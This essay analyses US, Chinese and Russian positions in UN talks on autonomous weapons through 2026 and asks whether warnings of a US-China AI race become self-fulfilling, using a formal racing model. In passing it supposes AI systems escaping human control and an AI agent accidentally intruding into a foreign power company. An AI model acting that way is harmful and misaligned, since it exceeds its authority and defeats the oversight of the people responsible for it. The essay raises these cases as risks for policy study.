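Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese compliance would be worth 100 units to the United States but has only a one-in-five chance, so the expected benefit is 20. A ban on all autonomous weapons might do 50 units of harm to US interests, because it would rule out drones that hunt for Chinese landing ships after losing contact with their operators. A ban only on autonomous weapons that target people might do 10 units of harm, since the defence of Taiwan depends mainly on sinking ships. The narrower treaty would then be worth joining even though China would probably cheat. Doubt about Chinese compliance is therefore a stronger objection to a total ban, which the commissioners were addressing, than to the mixture of bans and regulations that most governments now want.

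The doubt is reasonable. American governments of both parties concluded that Russia had broken the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, and China rejected a 2016 arbitration ruling on its claims in the South China Sea. But the commission's argument is hard to reconcile with the position of American diplomats in Geneva, who consider the existing laws of war sufficient. If China would ignore a new treaty, it might also ignore those laws.

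### American positions from 2018 to 2025

At the CCW meetings of 2018, under the first Trump administration, the United States opposed treaty negotiations, as did Russia, Israel, South Korea and Australia. Over the next two years, American diplomats argued that the task was to apply existing law. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) discusses what that law requires of autonomous functions. In the United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), the diplomats told the other delegations that one of the principal challenges was how to use the technology for humanitarian and security benefits.

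The Biden administration kept the same basic position in a friendlier form. In December 2021 its delegation rejected a binding treaty and proposed a voluntary code of conduct. The CCW's Sixth Review Conference ended that month without a mandate to negotiate.

In February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, the administration announced a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Its voluntary principles were based on Pentagon policy and covered all military AI, not just weapons. More than fifty governments endorsed it, but China and Russia did not. A State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense that it was "not the right time to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument". The reporter summarized the American concern as a fear that a treaty would hobble the countries "that actually comply". This is similar to the NSCAI's third reason, although it does not single out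 China.

The United States accepted some written prohibitions. In 2024 it submitted draft articles with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and four other countries, as listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The articles proposed prohibitions and other measures "on the basis of" existing humanitarian law, so they would have clarified the duties armies already have to civilians. In a submission to the UN that year, the United States also defended the expert group's mandate, saying it was clearly directed towards "the ultimate goal of producing an instrument".

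Votes in the UN General Assembly also indicate governments' views. Its resolutions are not binding, but they pass by majority, so no country can block them. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 by 164 votes to 5. The United States voted in favor, Russia voted against, and China abstained.

In November 2025 the committee passed another resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. This time the United States joined Russia in voting against, a much bigger change than any in the text, and China again abstained. The text was mild; according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), it asked the CCW's parties to finish the experts' work "with a view to future negotiation", and the campaign was disappointed that it did not demand immediate talks.

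| | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 CCW talks | Opposed treaty negotiations | Backed a ban on use but not on development | Opposed treaty negotiations |
| 2021 CCW talks | Proposed a voluntary code | Called for rules on military AI | Opposed a treaty |
| 2023 committee vote | For | Abstained | Against |
| 2025 committee vote | Against | Abstained | Against |
| November 2026 conference | Wanted a non-binding instrument | Open to a new protocol, by press accounts | Refused to "negotiate" |

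### The experts' text of September 2026

The experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. Their task was to agree on elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding. Some delegations feared that the group would reach agreement only by cutting everything controversial. The peace organisation WILPF reported that in March 2026 Belgium warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

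In *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions to a draft most others supported. A senior diplomat told her that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States had also formally approached at least six countries to win support for its view of the text, which one diplomat took as a sign that it was trying to reach consensus.

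The experts adopted their report on September 4. They agreed on:

- a description of lethal autonomous weapons;
- a statement that humanitarian law applies to them;
- a requirement for human judgement and control, so that their use complies with the law;
- measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records how governments reacted the following week. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. France listed issues the experts had left unresolved, such as legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a machine's ability to change its own mission parameters.

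The American delegate praised the report, especially the agreement on how to describe the weapons, which had "long eluded us". The delegate said the next stage would need several years, more sessions and subgroups on technical questions. The delegate also suggested that countries voluntarily exchange information about how they follow the law, and did not mention China or any other rival. Russia's delegate saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions and wanted each country to choose its own form of human control.

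In a statement only a few sentences long, China's delegate welcomed the report, supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and hoped for a "mutually acceptable mandate". Austria and South Africa asked for negotiations at the same meeting, but China did not.

### The November conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on November 16, 2026. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), a Reuters report, describes several rival plans. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty.

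| Plan | Length of talks | Would the result be binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-country group | One year | Yes |
| Conference chair | Two years | Yes |
| Britain, France and Germany | Not reported | Left open |
| United States | Five years | No |
| Final decision | Two years, 2027–2028 | Left open |

The Americans had explained their plan in a working paper on November 4. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports four main arguments from it: existing humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons; nobody has established that they are inherently indiscriminate or excessively injurious; governments can adopt and update voluntary rules faster than a treaty; and a treaty would create separate legal regimes, because it would apply only to the countries that ratified it.

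The paper also argued that the appropriate use of autonomy can "reduce the risks to civilians as compared to weapons without such capabilities". This is plausible for some weapons, since a missile that recognises a warship is less likely to hit a ferry. It is a good reason not to ban all autonomous weapons, but it does not justify permitting those whose operators cannot predict what they will attack. There is also little evidence from recent wars, since the known figures for the Iran campaign measure speed rather than harm to civilians.

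The objection about separate regimes comes closest to the China argument. If the United States ratified a treaty and China did not, the treaty would bind American forces but not Chinese ones. The same is true of every treaty, however, and voluntary rules would put China under even less of an obligation.

Russia did most of the obstructing. It objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued informally to get around its veto (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026, drawing on Politico and NPR). Diplomats accused the Russians of filibustering but said the Americans were looking for a text that everyone could accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of The Guardian's reporting.

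The conference ended before dawn on Saturday, November 21. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

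The United States did not get everything it wanted either. The talks will last two years, not five, and may still produce a binding protocol. American acceptance of these terms suggests somewhat more flexibility than Russia showed. It does not show that the United States would have accepted a treaty mandate, because Russia's refusal meant it did not have to use its own veto.

Counts of the countries opposing the US position vary because they measure different things. Stop Killer Robots says that 130 countries support a binding treaty. At the conference, it counted 98 that supported one or were open to negotiating one. Before the conference, 50 countries had signed an Irish-led call for a strict mandate with 25 days of negotiations in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

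China's part in November is less well documented than America's. Bot Mutiny reports that China and Iran, along with European and NATO countries, expressed "support or willingness for a new protocol". That phrase is loose, since the same article says Britain, France and Germany resisted a binding law. But Stanciuc, citing two EU diplomats, lists the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel among the countries that resisted binding rules, and does not list China.

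These accounts record only one American reference to China in Geneva. The US delegation said that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons that same week. The delegation cited China as a partner in discussing restraint rather than warning about it, but still declined to accept a treaty.

### What China wants to ban

In April 2018 China became the first of the major military powers to say that it wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It wanted to ban their use but not their development, and it defined them very narrowly. A Chinese working paper that month listed five characteristics:

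- the weapon is lethal;
- no human intervenes at any point in its operation;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills indiscriminately;
- it can learn and expand its abilities beyond what people expect.

In 2022 China used a similar list to describe "unacceptable" weapons, and called those that remain under human control "acceptable".

If a weapon must have all five characteristics, the ban would cover almost nothing. Few commanders would want a weapon that they could not stop and that might evolve into something else, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate weapons. A drone that searches the Taiwan Strait for landing ships, chooses one and attacks it without human approval would fit the experts' description, but it would fall outside China's definition of an unacceptable weapon if its operator could recall it.

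China's broader statements are more supportive of international rules. At the 2021 Review Conference its ambassador, Li Song, called for international rules on military AI and opposed using the technology to seek "absolute military superiority", according to SCMP's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. In October 2025 Chinese diplomats urged countries to show restraint in developing AI weapons, according to the English text of their speech from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025). They supported negotiating a binding treaty "when conditions are ripe", after countries had agreed on the weapons' definition and characteristics and on the scope of regulation.

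A month later, China (2025) defended the consensus rule in a paper for the CCW and asked for a balance between legitimate military needs and humanitarian concerns. Russia has asked for much the same balance. In June 2026, Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, called military AI an "irreversible trend", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

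### Is China sincere?

Sceptics think China wants credit for supporting a ban without having to give up any weapon. The PLA specialist Elsa Kania wrote in 2018 of China's "strategic ambiguity". The five-part definition would leave the PLA free to use nearly everything it is known to be developing, and a ban on use alone would let it build the rest. China also says the time must be ripe for a ban, but sets no deadline. Its support has carried little risk, because Russia and the United States were always likely to stop a treaty before China had to sign one.

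Some evidence points the other way. China accepted the CCW's ban on blinding lasers, a weapon it had been developing. The Communist Party's insistence on control may also make it wary of autonomous weapons. In September 2026 China joined the consensus on a description of autonomous weapons much broader than its own definition. This met one of the conditions China had set a year earlier, and China was reportedly open to a protocol two months later. But the experts' text is not binding and does not decide which of the weapons a treaty would prohibit, so China gave up little by agreeing to it.

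Both accounts may be partly right. Chinese leaders could sincerely want a narrow ban and also be pleased to see the United States take the blame for the lack of a broad one.

Treaty negotiations would have provided better evidence. If China had insisted on its five characteristics, other countries would have seen how little it was offering, and the NSCAI's doubts would have looked well founded. Those doubts would have looked weaker if China had accepted limits on weapons that the PLA wants. The United States would have risked little by negotiating, since it could have vetoed the text or declined to ratify it.

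### How much does the China argument explain?

American statements don't mention China, but that is not strong evidence that China is unimportant to the policy, because diplomats have good reasons not to cite it. Saying "we need these weapons because of China" would invite India to say the same about China and Pakistan, and would weaken the claim that the American position is based on law.

A treaty would also limit the Pentagon's options against China, because American planners want drones that can attack Chinese ships even when the PLA jams their signals. With $54.6 billion requested for the Pentagon's new autonomous warfare office, officials have more to lose from a treaty than they did in 2018. This probably makes the Pentagon less willing to accept limits, whatever the State Department says in Geneva.

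Other evidence suggests that the United States would have opposed a treaty even without China. It stayed out of the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, and China was not its main reason. The Pentagon issued its first policy on autonomous weapons in 2012, long before the NSCAI, and allowed them subject to review and "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Biden administration and both Trump administrations opposed a binding treaty. Israel, Britain and Turkey have also resisted one, though none of them is preparing to defend Taiwan.

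The China argument is also a poor explanation for why the American position hardened. Biden's officials worried about China at least as much as their successors did. They launched Replicator to counter it, and still voted for the General Assembly's resolutions. The US vote changed after Trump returned to office, although China's position had barely changed. A more general dislike of international rules fits the timing better. The further hardening that Le Poidevin reported in 2026 came during and after the war with Iran, in which American forces relied heavily on AI.

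The United States proposed voluntary rules on autonomous weapons instead of asking for a treaty with safeguards against Chinese cheating. Its objection to new legal obligations explains that choice better than fear of cheating does, because negotiators who were mainly worried about cheating would probably have asked for safeguards. A protocol on autonomous weapons could wait to take effect until China ratified it, just as the 1996 nuclear test ban cannot take effect until 44 named countries, including China and the United States, have ratified it. A protocol could also let members leave quickly if a rival broke it.

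The argument had even less effect on the immediate result in November, because Russia would have blocked negotiations whatever the United States did. American opposition matters more through its effect on other countries. Russia can resist more easily when the United States also objects, and allies such as Japan and South Korea would find it harder to oppose a treaty that Washington supported. A treaty negotiated outside the CCW would not need Russia's consent, but it would be less useful if the United States and China did not join, because their rivalry is the main reason to have one.

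## Can exaggerated warnings create the race they describe?

An exaggerated warning can help start a race if the country that hears it speeds up and its rival responds. Since 2017, several scholars have argued that American talk of an AI race with China could have this effect. This is plausible, and Beijing has reacted to some American measures, especially the controls on chip exports. But China set its AI ambitions before American alarm became widespread, and there is little sign so far that the alarm has led it to race for AGI.

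### How a false belief could come true

In a security dilemma, each state arms to protect itself and alarms the other by doing so. Suppose the United States stores thousands of attack drones on Taiwan to stop an invasion. Chinese leaders cannot be sure that the drones are only for defence, because the same machines could sink ships in Chinese ports. They order more drones and jammers, and American planners read the order as preparation for an attack. Both sides end up less secure, even if neither was wrong about the other at the start.

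In a self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief prompts actions that make it true. The United States might wrongly believe that China has a crash programme to build AGI, and start its own. China might then start one in response, and the people who gave the first warning would conclude that they had been right. The theory is hard to test because an outside observer would struggle to tell this from a case in which China had meant to race all along.

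In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the race narrative from an actual race and argued that both carry risks, including cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of AI ethics guidelines, drew on their work and concluded that a race makes technical precautions less likely whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

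In a passage from *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that appears in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a US-Chinese race for global dominance largely a fiction. He argues that a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win" and that the strong version of the story comes almost entirely from the West. He still thinks it plausible that AI could give the leading country an advantage that lasts indefinitely. He also worries about leaders who disagree over what is at stake, and asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if officials had disagreed sharply about what the weapons could do.

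By October 2026, Rendall and colleagues had turned these concerns into a full argument about international security. They think China is not obviously racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but "may feel compelled to do so" if the race narrative takes hold. America could then lose the race, the race could lead to war, or both countries could lose control of the AI they had built.

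On war, they argue that AI worsens the security dilemma because rivals can't count it the way they count missiles, so each side may misjudge the balance of power. A government that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. They grant that this is unlikely for now, since leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. On loss of control, they quote a 2025 strategy paper's warning that a race could push officials to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control". Two of the paper's three authors are Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who did much to persuade Washington that it was in a race.

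The publications on this question are not fully independent of one another. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote three of them: the 2018 paper, *When the Chips Are Down*, and a much-cited article on China's attitude to AGI. Rendall and colleagues rely on him for their main claim about who promotes the narrative. He may still be right, but agreement among these four works is weaker support than agreement among four separate investigations would be.

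### Is there an arms race at all?

Paul Scharre writes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (CNAS, 2021), "There is no AI arms race." Political scientists usually reserve the term for rivals that build up their forces unusually fast because of each other. AI and autonomous systems together took less than 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget around 2020, which is hard to describe as an unusual build-up. Even Michael Griffin, the Pentagon official who asked for more AI spending in 2018, whom Scharre quotes, said there might be an AI arms race "but we're not yet in it".

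Most scholars accept part of this objection. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), they tend to agree that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology, but that there could be one in military applications. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) predicted many AI arms races among many countries rather than a single contest between two.

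Scharre's objection has weakened since 2021. The Pentagon has requested $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare in 2027, and if Congress approves it, American spending will have risen very fast. But rapid spending growth is an arms race only if each side is reacting to the other, and officials justified the request mainly by citing Ukraine.

Although Scharre saw no arms race, he warned that the perception of one could lead competitors to skimp on testing and deploy unsafe systems. Pete Hegseth's insistence on speed in his January 2026 strategy suggests that Scharre was right to worry.

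### A model with two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

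A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the trailing team can overtake only by choosing a level below *s* − *d*. It then wins, and its project succeeds with a probability of almost *s* − *d*, which is also the value of its gamble. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the trailing team values that at 1 − *e*. It will therefore stay behind as long as:

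*s* × (1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*

which simplifies to:

*s* ≤ *d* ÷ *e*

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without being overtaken, so it chooses *d* ÷ *e* or 1, whichever is smaller. A bigger lead allows more safety, and greater enmity allows less.

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that these teams judge the lead correctly. Exaggerated warnings matter when the leader misjudges its lead. In the table, the leader is actually ahead by 0.6.

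| Lead the leader believes it has | Enmity | Safety it chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In the model, when enmity is 1, a leader that thinks its lead is only 0.1 raises the chance of disaster from 40 to 90 per cent. It gains nothing, since it would have won anyway. Warnings that China has almost caught up can therefore do damage by reducing the lead Americans believe they have, and warnings that a Chinese victory would end freedom can do damage by raising enmity.

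The model also showed that more information can raise the risk of disaster, which surprised its creators. If two teams draw their capabilities at random between 0 and 1, with enmity at 1, the chance of disaster is one half when neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. It rises to two thirds when each knows both capabilities, because teams that see they are closely matched cut their precautions. More competitors also raise the risk. With five teams, the chances are 80 and 83 per cent respectively, which is a reason to worry about rivalry among American companies even if China is not racing.

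### What the model leaves out

The numbers have no real units, so nobody can say whether America's lead over China is 0.6 or 0.1. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that there are so many possible measures that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants".

The model also assumes a single finish line and a winner who takes everything. Lawfare objects that military AI has no finish line, and that rivals copy new techniques so quickly that racing ahead often speeds them up too. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology quoted by the Lowy Institute, doubts that superintelligence would give any country a decisive advantage. If he is right, there is less to win by taking risks. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) questions whether going fast is in a competitor's own interest, even if everyone is visibly doing it.

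Precautions do not always slow a military down, either. A drone that attacks its own side is no use to a commander, so testing can be part of making a weapon work. The model also assumes a disaster in which everyone loses everything, and a failed drone would not do that much damage. The model fits a race to build superintelligence much better than it fits most of what the Pentagon buys.

The model treats capability as fixed, so the trailing team cannot respond to an alarmed leader by investing more. The calculation therefore shows how a false belief can make the leader reckless, but not whether it also leads the rival to race. Answering that requires evidence of how China has behaved.

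### How China has responded

The clearest Chinese reaction has been to US chip controls, which Washington justified largely by the race. A January 2025 essay in *MIT Technology Review*, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki, argues that the controls backfired by speeding up China's drive for self-sufficiency. Beijing's later decision to steer its technology companies away from Nvidia's H200 chips fits that account. But China had made self-sufficiency in chips a goal years before the 2022 controls, so the controls strengthened an existing policy. China was also reacting to lost supplies, and would probably have reacted in much the same way if Washington had imposed the controls without mentioning a race.

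Evidence that American words alone change Chinese policy is thinner. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant complained about the plan's opening line, which describes a race for global dominance. The participant said it made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single secondhand account, but it describes how a narrative could do harm without any order from the leadership, by weakening advocates of caution in the rival country.

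The Chinese government's public response that week was conciliatory. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for governing AI that called for "global solidarity", according to an article by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke in The Wire China. In February 2025, Chinese scientists and policy experts had launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, with government support. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see this as evidence of a strong appetite for cooperation. But Beijing gives up little by making such statements, and they let it look more responsible than Washington.

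Both sides have taken measures that made contact harder. The international network of AI safety institutes left Chinese institutions out, and the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. China told its leading AI experts to avoid travelling to America, reportedly for fear that they would reveal secrets or be detained.

Military reactions are the hardest to trace, because readers could not normally tell from a PLA purchase notice whether an American programme such as Replicator had prompted the request. PLA writers study American forces closely, as both a model and an enemy, so the PLA probably responds to what the Pentagon builds. It would have reason to do so even if no American official had exaggerated China's strength.

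### Is Beijing pursuing AGI?

China's main AI plans give AGI little or no attention. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's explanation is that most of the government's influential advisers doubted in 2025 that AGI was close, and that top leaders had not made it a national target. The leaders wanted AI to help the economy move beyond cheap exports. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which spread through an economy over decades, whereas Americans who fear a race tend to compare it to the atomic bomb.

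Chinese researchers also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that ever-larger language models will be enough, and the prominent computer scientist Andrew Yao argues that true AGI needs a body that can act in the world. The Chinese term for AGI also means something closer to "general-purpose AI". A Chinese official who promises progress towards it may therefore mean something much less dramatic than an American reader would assume.

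Some evidence does suggest Chinese interest in AGI. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Chinese investment of 1 trillion yuan in AI and robotics as a sign of government interest. But the Bank of China, a state-owned commercial bank, announced that investment, and the money is for the industry as a whole rather than for a programme to build AGI.

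This evidence goes out of date quickly, which is the strongest reason for caution. Advisers who thought AGI was distant in 2025 may have changed their minds since. If China began racing in 2027, that would fit the self-fulfilling prophecy, but also the simpler explanation that Chinese leaders had watched AI improve and decided they wanted it.

### The talks of 2026

By the spring of 2026 the United States and China were considering official talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading for the United States, though around that time he wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

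In mid-September, however, Curi and Caputo's *Scoop* (2026) reported in Axios that Washington was open to discussing "shared risks". Bessent called that weekend's meeting on trade and AI "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive.

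Days later, Presidents Trump and Xi met at the White House and agreed to set up a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recounts that Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the two presidents would advance a dialogue on "superintelligence", the administration's preferred word, when they next met in Shenzhen the following week. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

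An alert channel deals with one part of the security dilemma. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, a quick call might stop Beijing from treating the intrusion as an attack. But the channel would not remove either side's reason to hurry. In June, Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the superpowers, and the September deal did not amount to one.

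Exchanging test methods could do more, because it would make safety easier for both countries. The United States did something similar during the Cold War, when it shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues argue that the same logic applies to AI, since no state gains if its rival loses control of a dangerous system. Two rivals can tell each other how they test an AI system without revealing how good it is, so the danger of knowledge in the model is less of a problem here than it looks.

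The talks count against the strongest form of the argument that warnings of a race are self-fulfilling. Nine years of rhetoric about a race did not prevent them, and the administration that opened them had adopted the race as its slogan. But Trump's reason for refusing guardrails shows that the narrative can still limit what such talks achieve.

### The danger of underrating a rival

China has its own reasons to build up. It wants to be able to take Taiwan, it faces American forces near its coast, and its leaders expect AI to raise productivity as the population ages. China announced its goal of leading the world in AI in 2017, two years before the White House and the Pentagon issued the AI strategies that CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) describes. American warnings about that goal cannot have caused it. Historians still disagree about a similar question from the missile gap, whether Moscow would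 have built its missiles anyway.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the case for alarm, arguing that China "isn't at all out of the game yet". He also argues that a healthy lead would let America slow down at the critical moment and spend the time on safety. The racing model supports this argument, since a larger lead (*d*) allows more safety (*s*). If a warning persuades Congress to fund research that widens the lead, it could make the outcome safer.

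For that to happen, China must not respond by speeding up as well, and American leaders must notice that they are ahead and be willing to use the time this gives them. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the last condition will be met, because the Trump administration has sought dominance in AI while showing little concern about whether people could control superintelligence. Hegseth has treated America's lead as a reason to go faster.

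In the same model, a complacent leader can lose the race. Suppose its real lead is 0.1 but it believes the lead is 0.6, with enmity at 1. It chooses a safety level of 0.6. The rival can then win by choosing a level just under 0.5, and will do so because it places no value on the leader's success. The chance of disaster is slightly over 50 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if the leader had estimated its lead accurately. But the leader loses, which it considers as bad as a disaster.

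American analysts have made this kind of mistake about China, for example about its stealth fighters and nuclear warheads. An official who kept quiet about a real Chinese advance to avoid provoking a race would deprive Congress of information it needs, and the PLA would know about the advance anyway. The argument that warnings can be self-fulfilling is a reason to check a warning before repeating it and to leave out talk of inevitable conflict, but not a reason to withhold a warning that the evidence supports.
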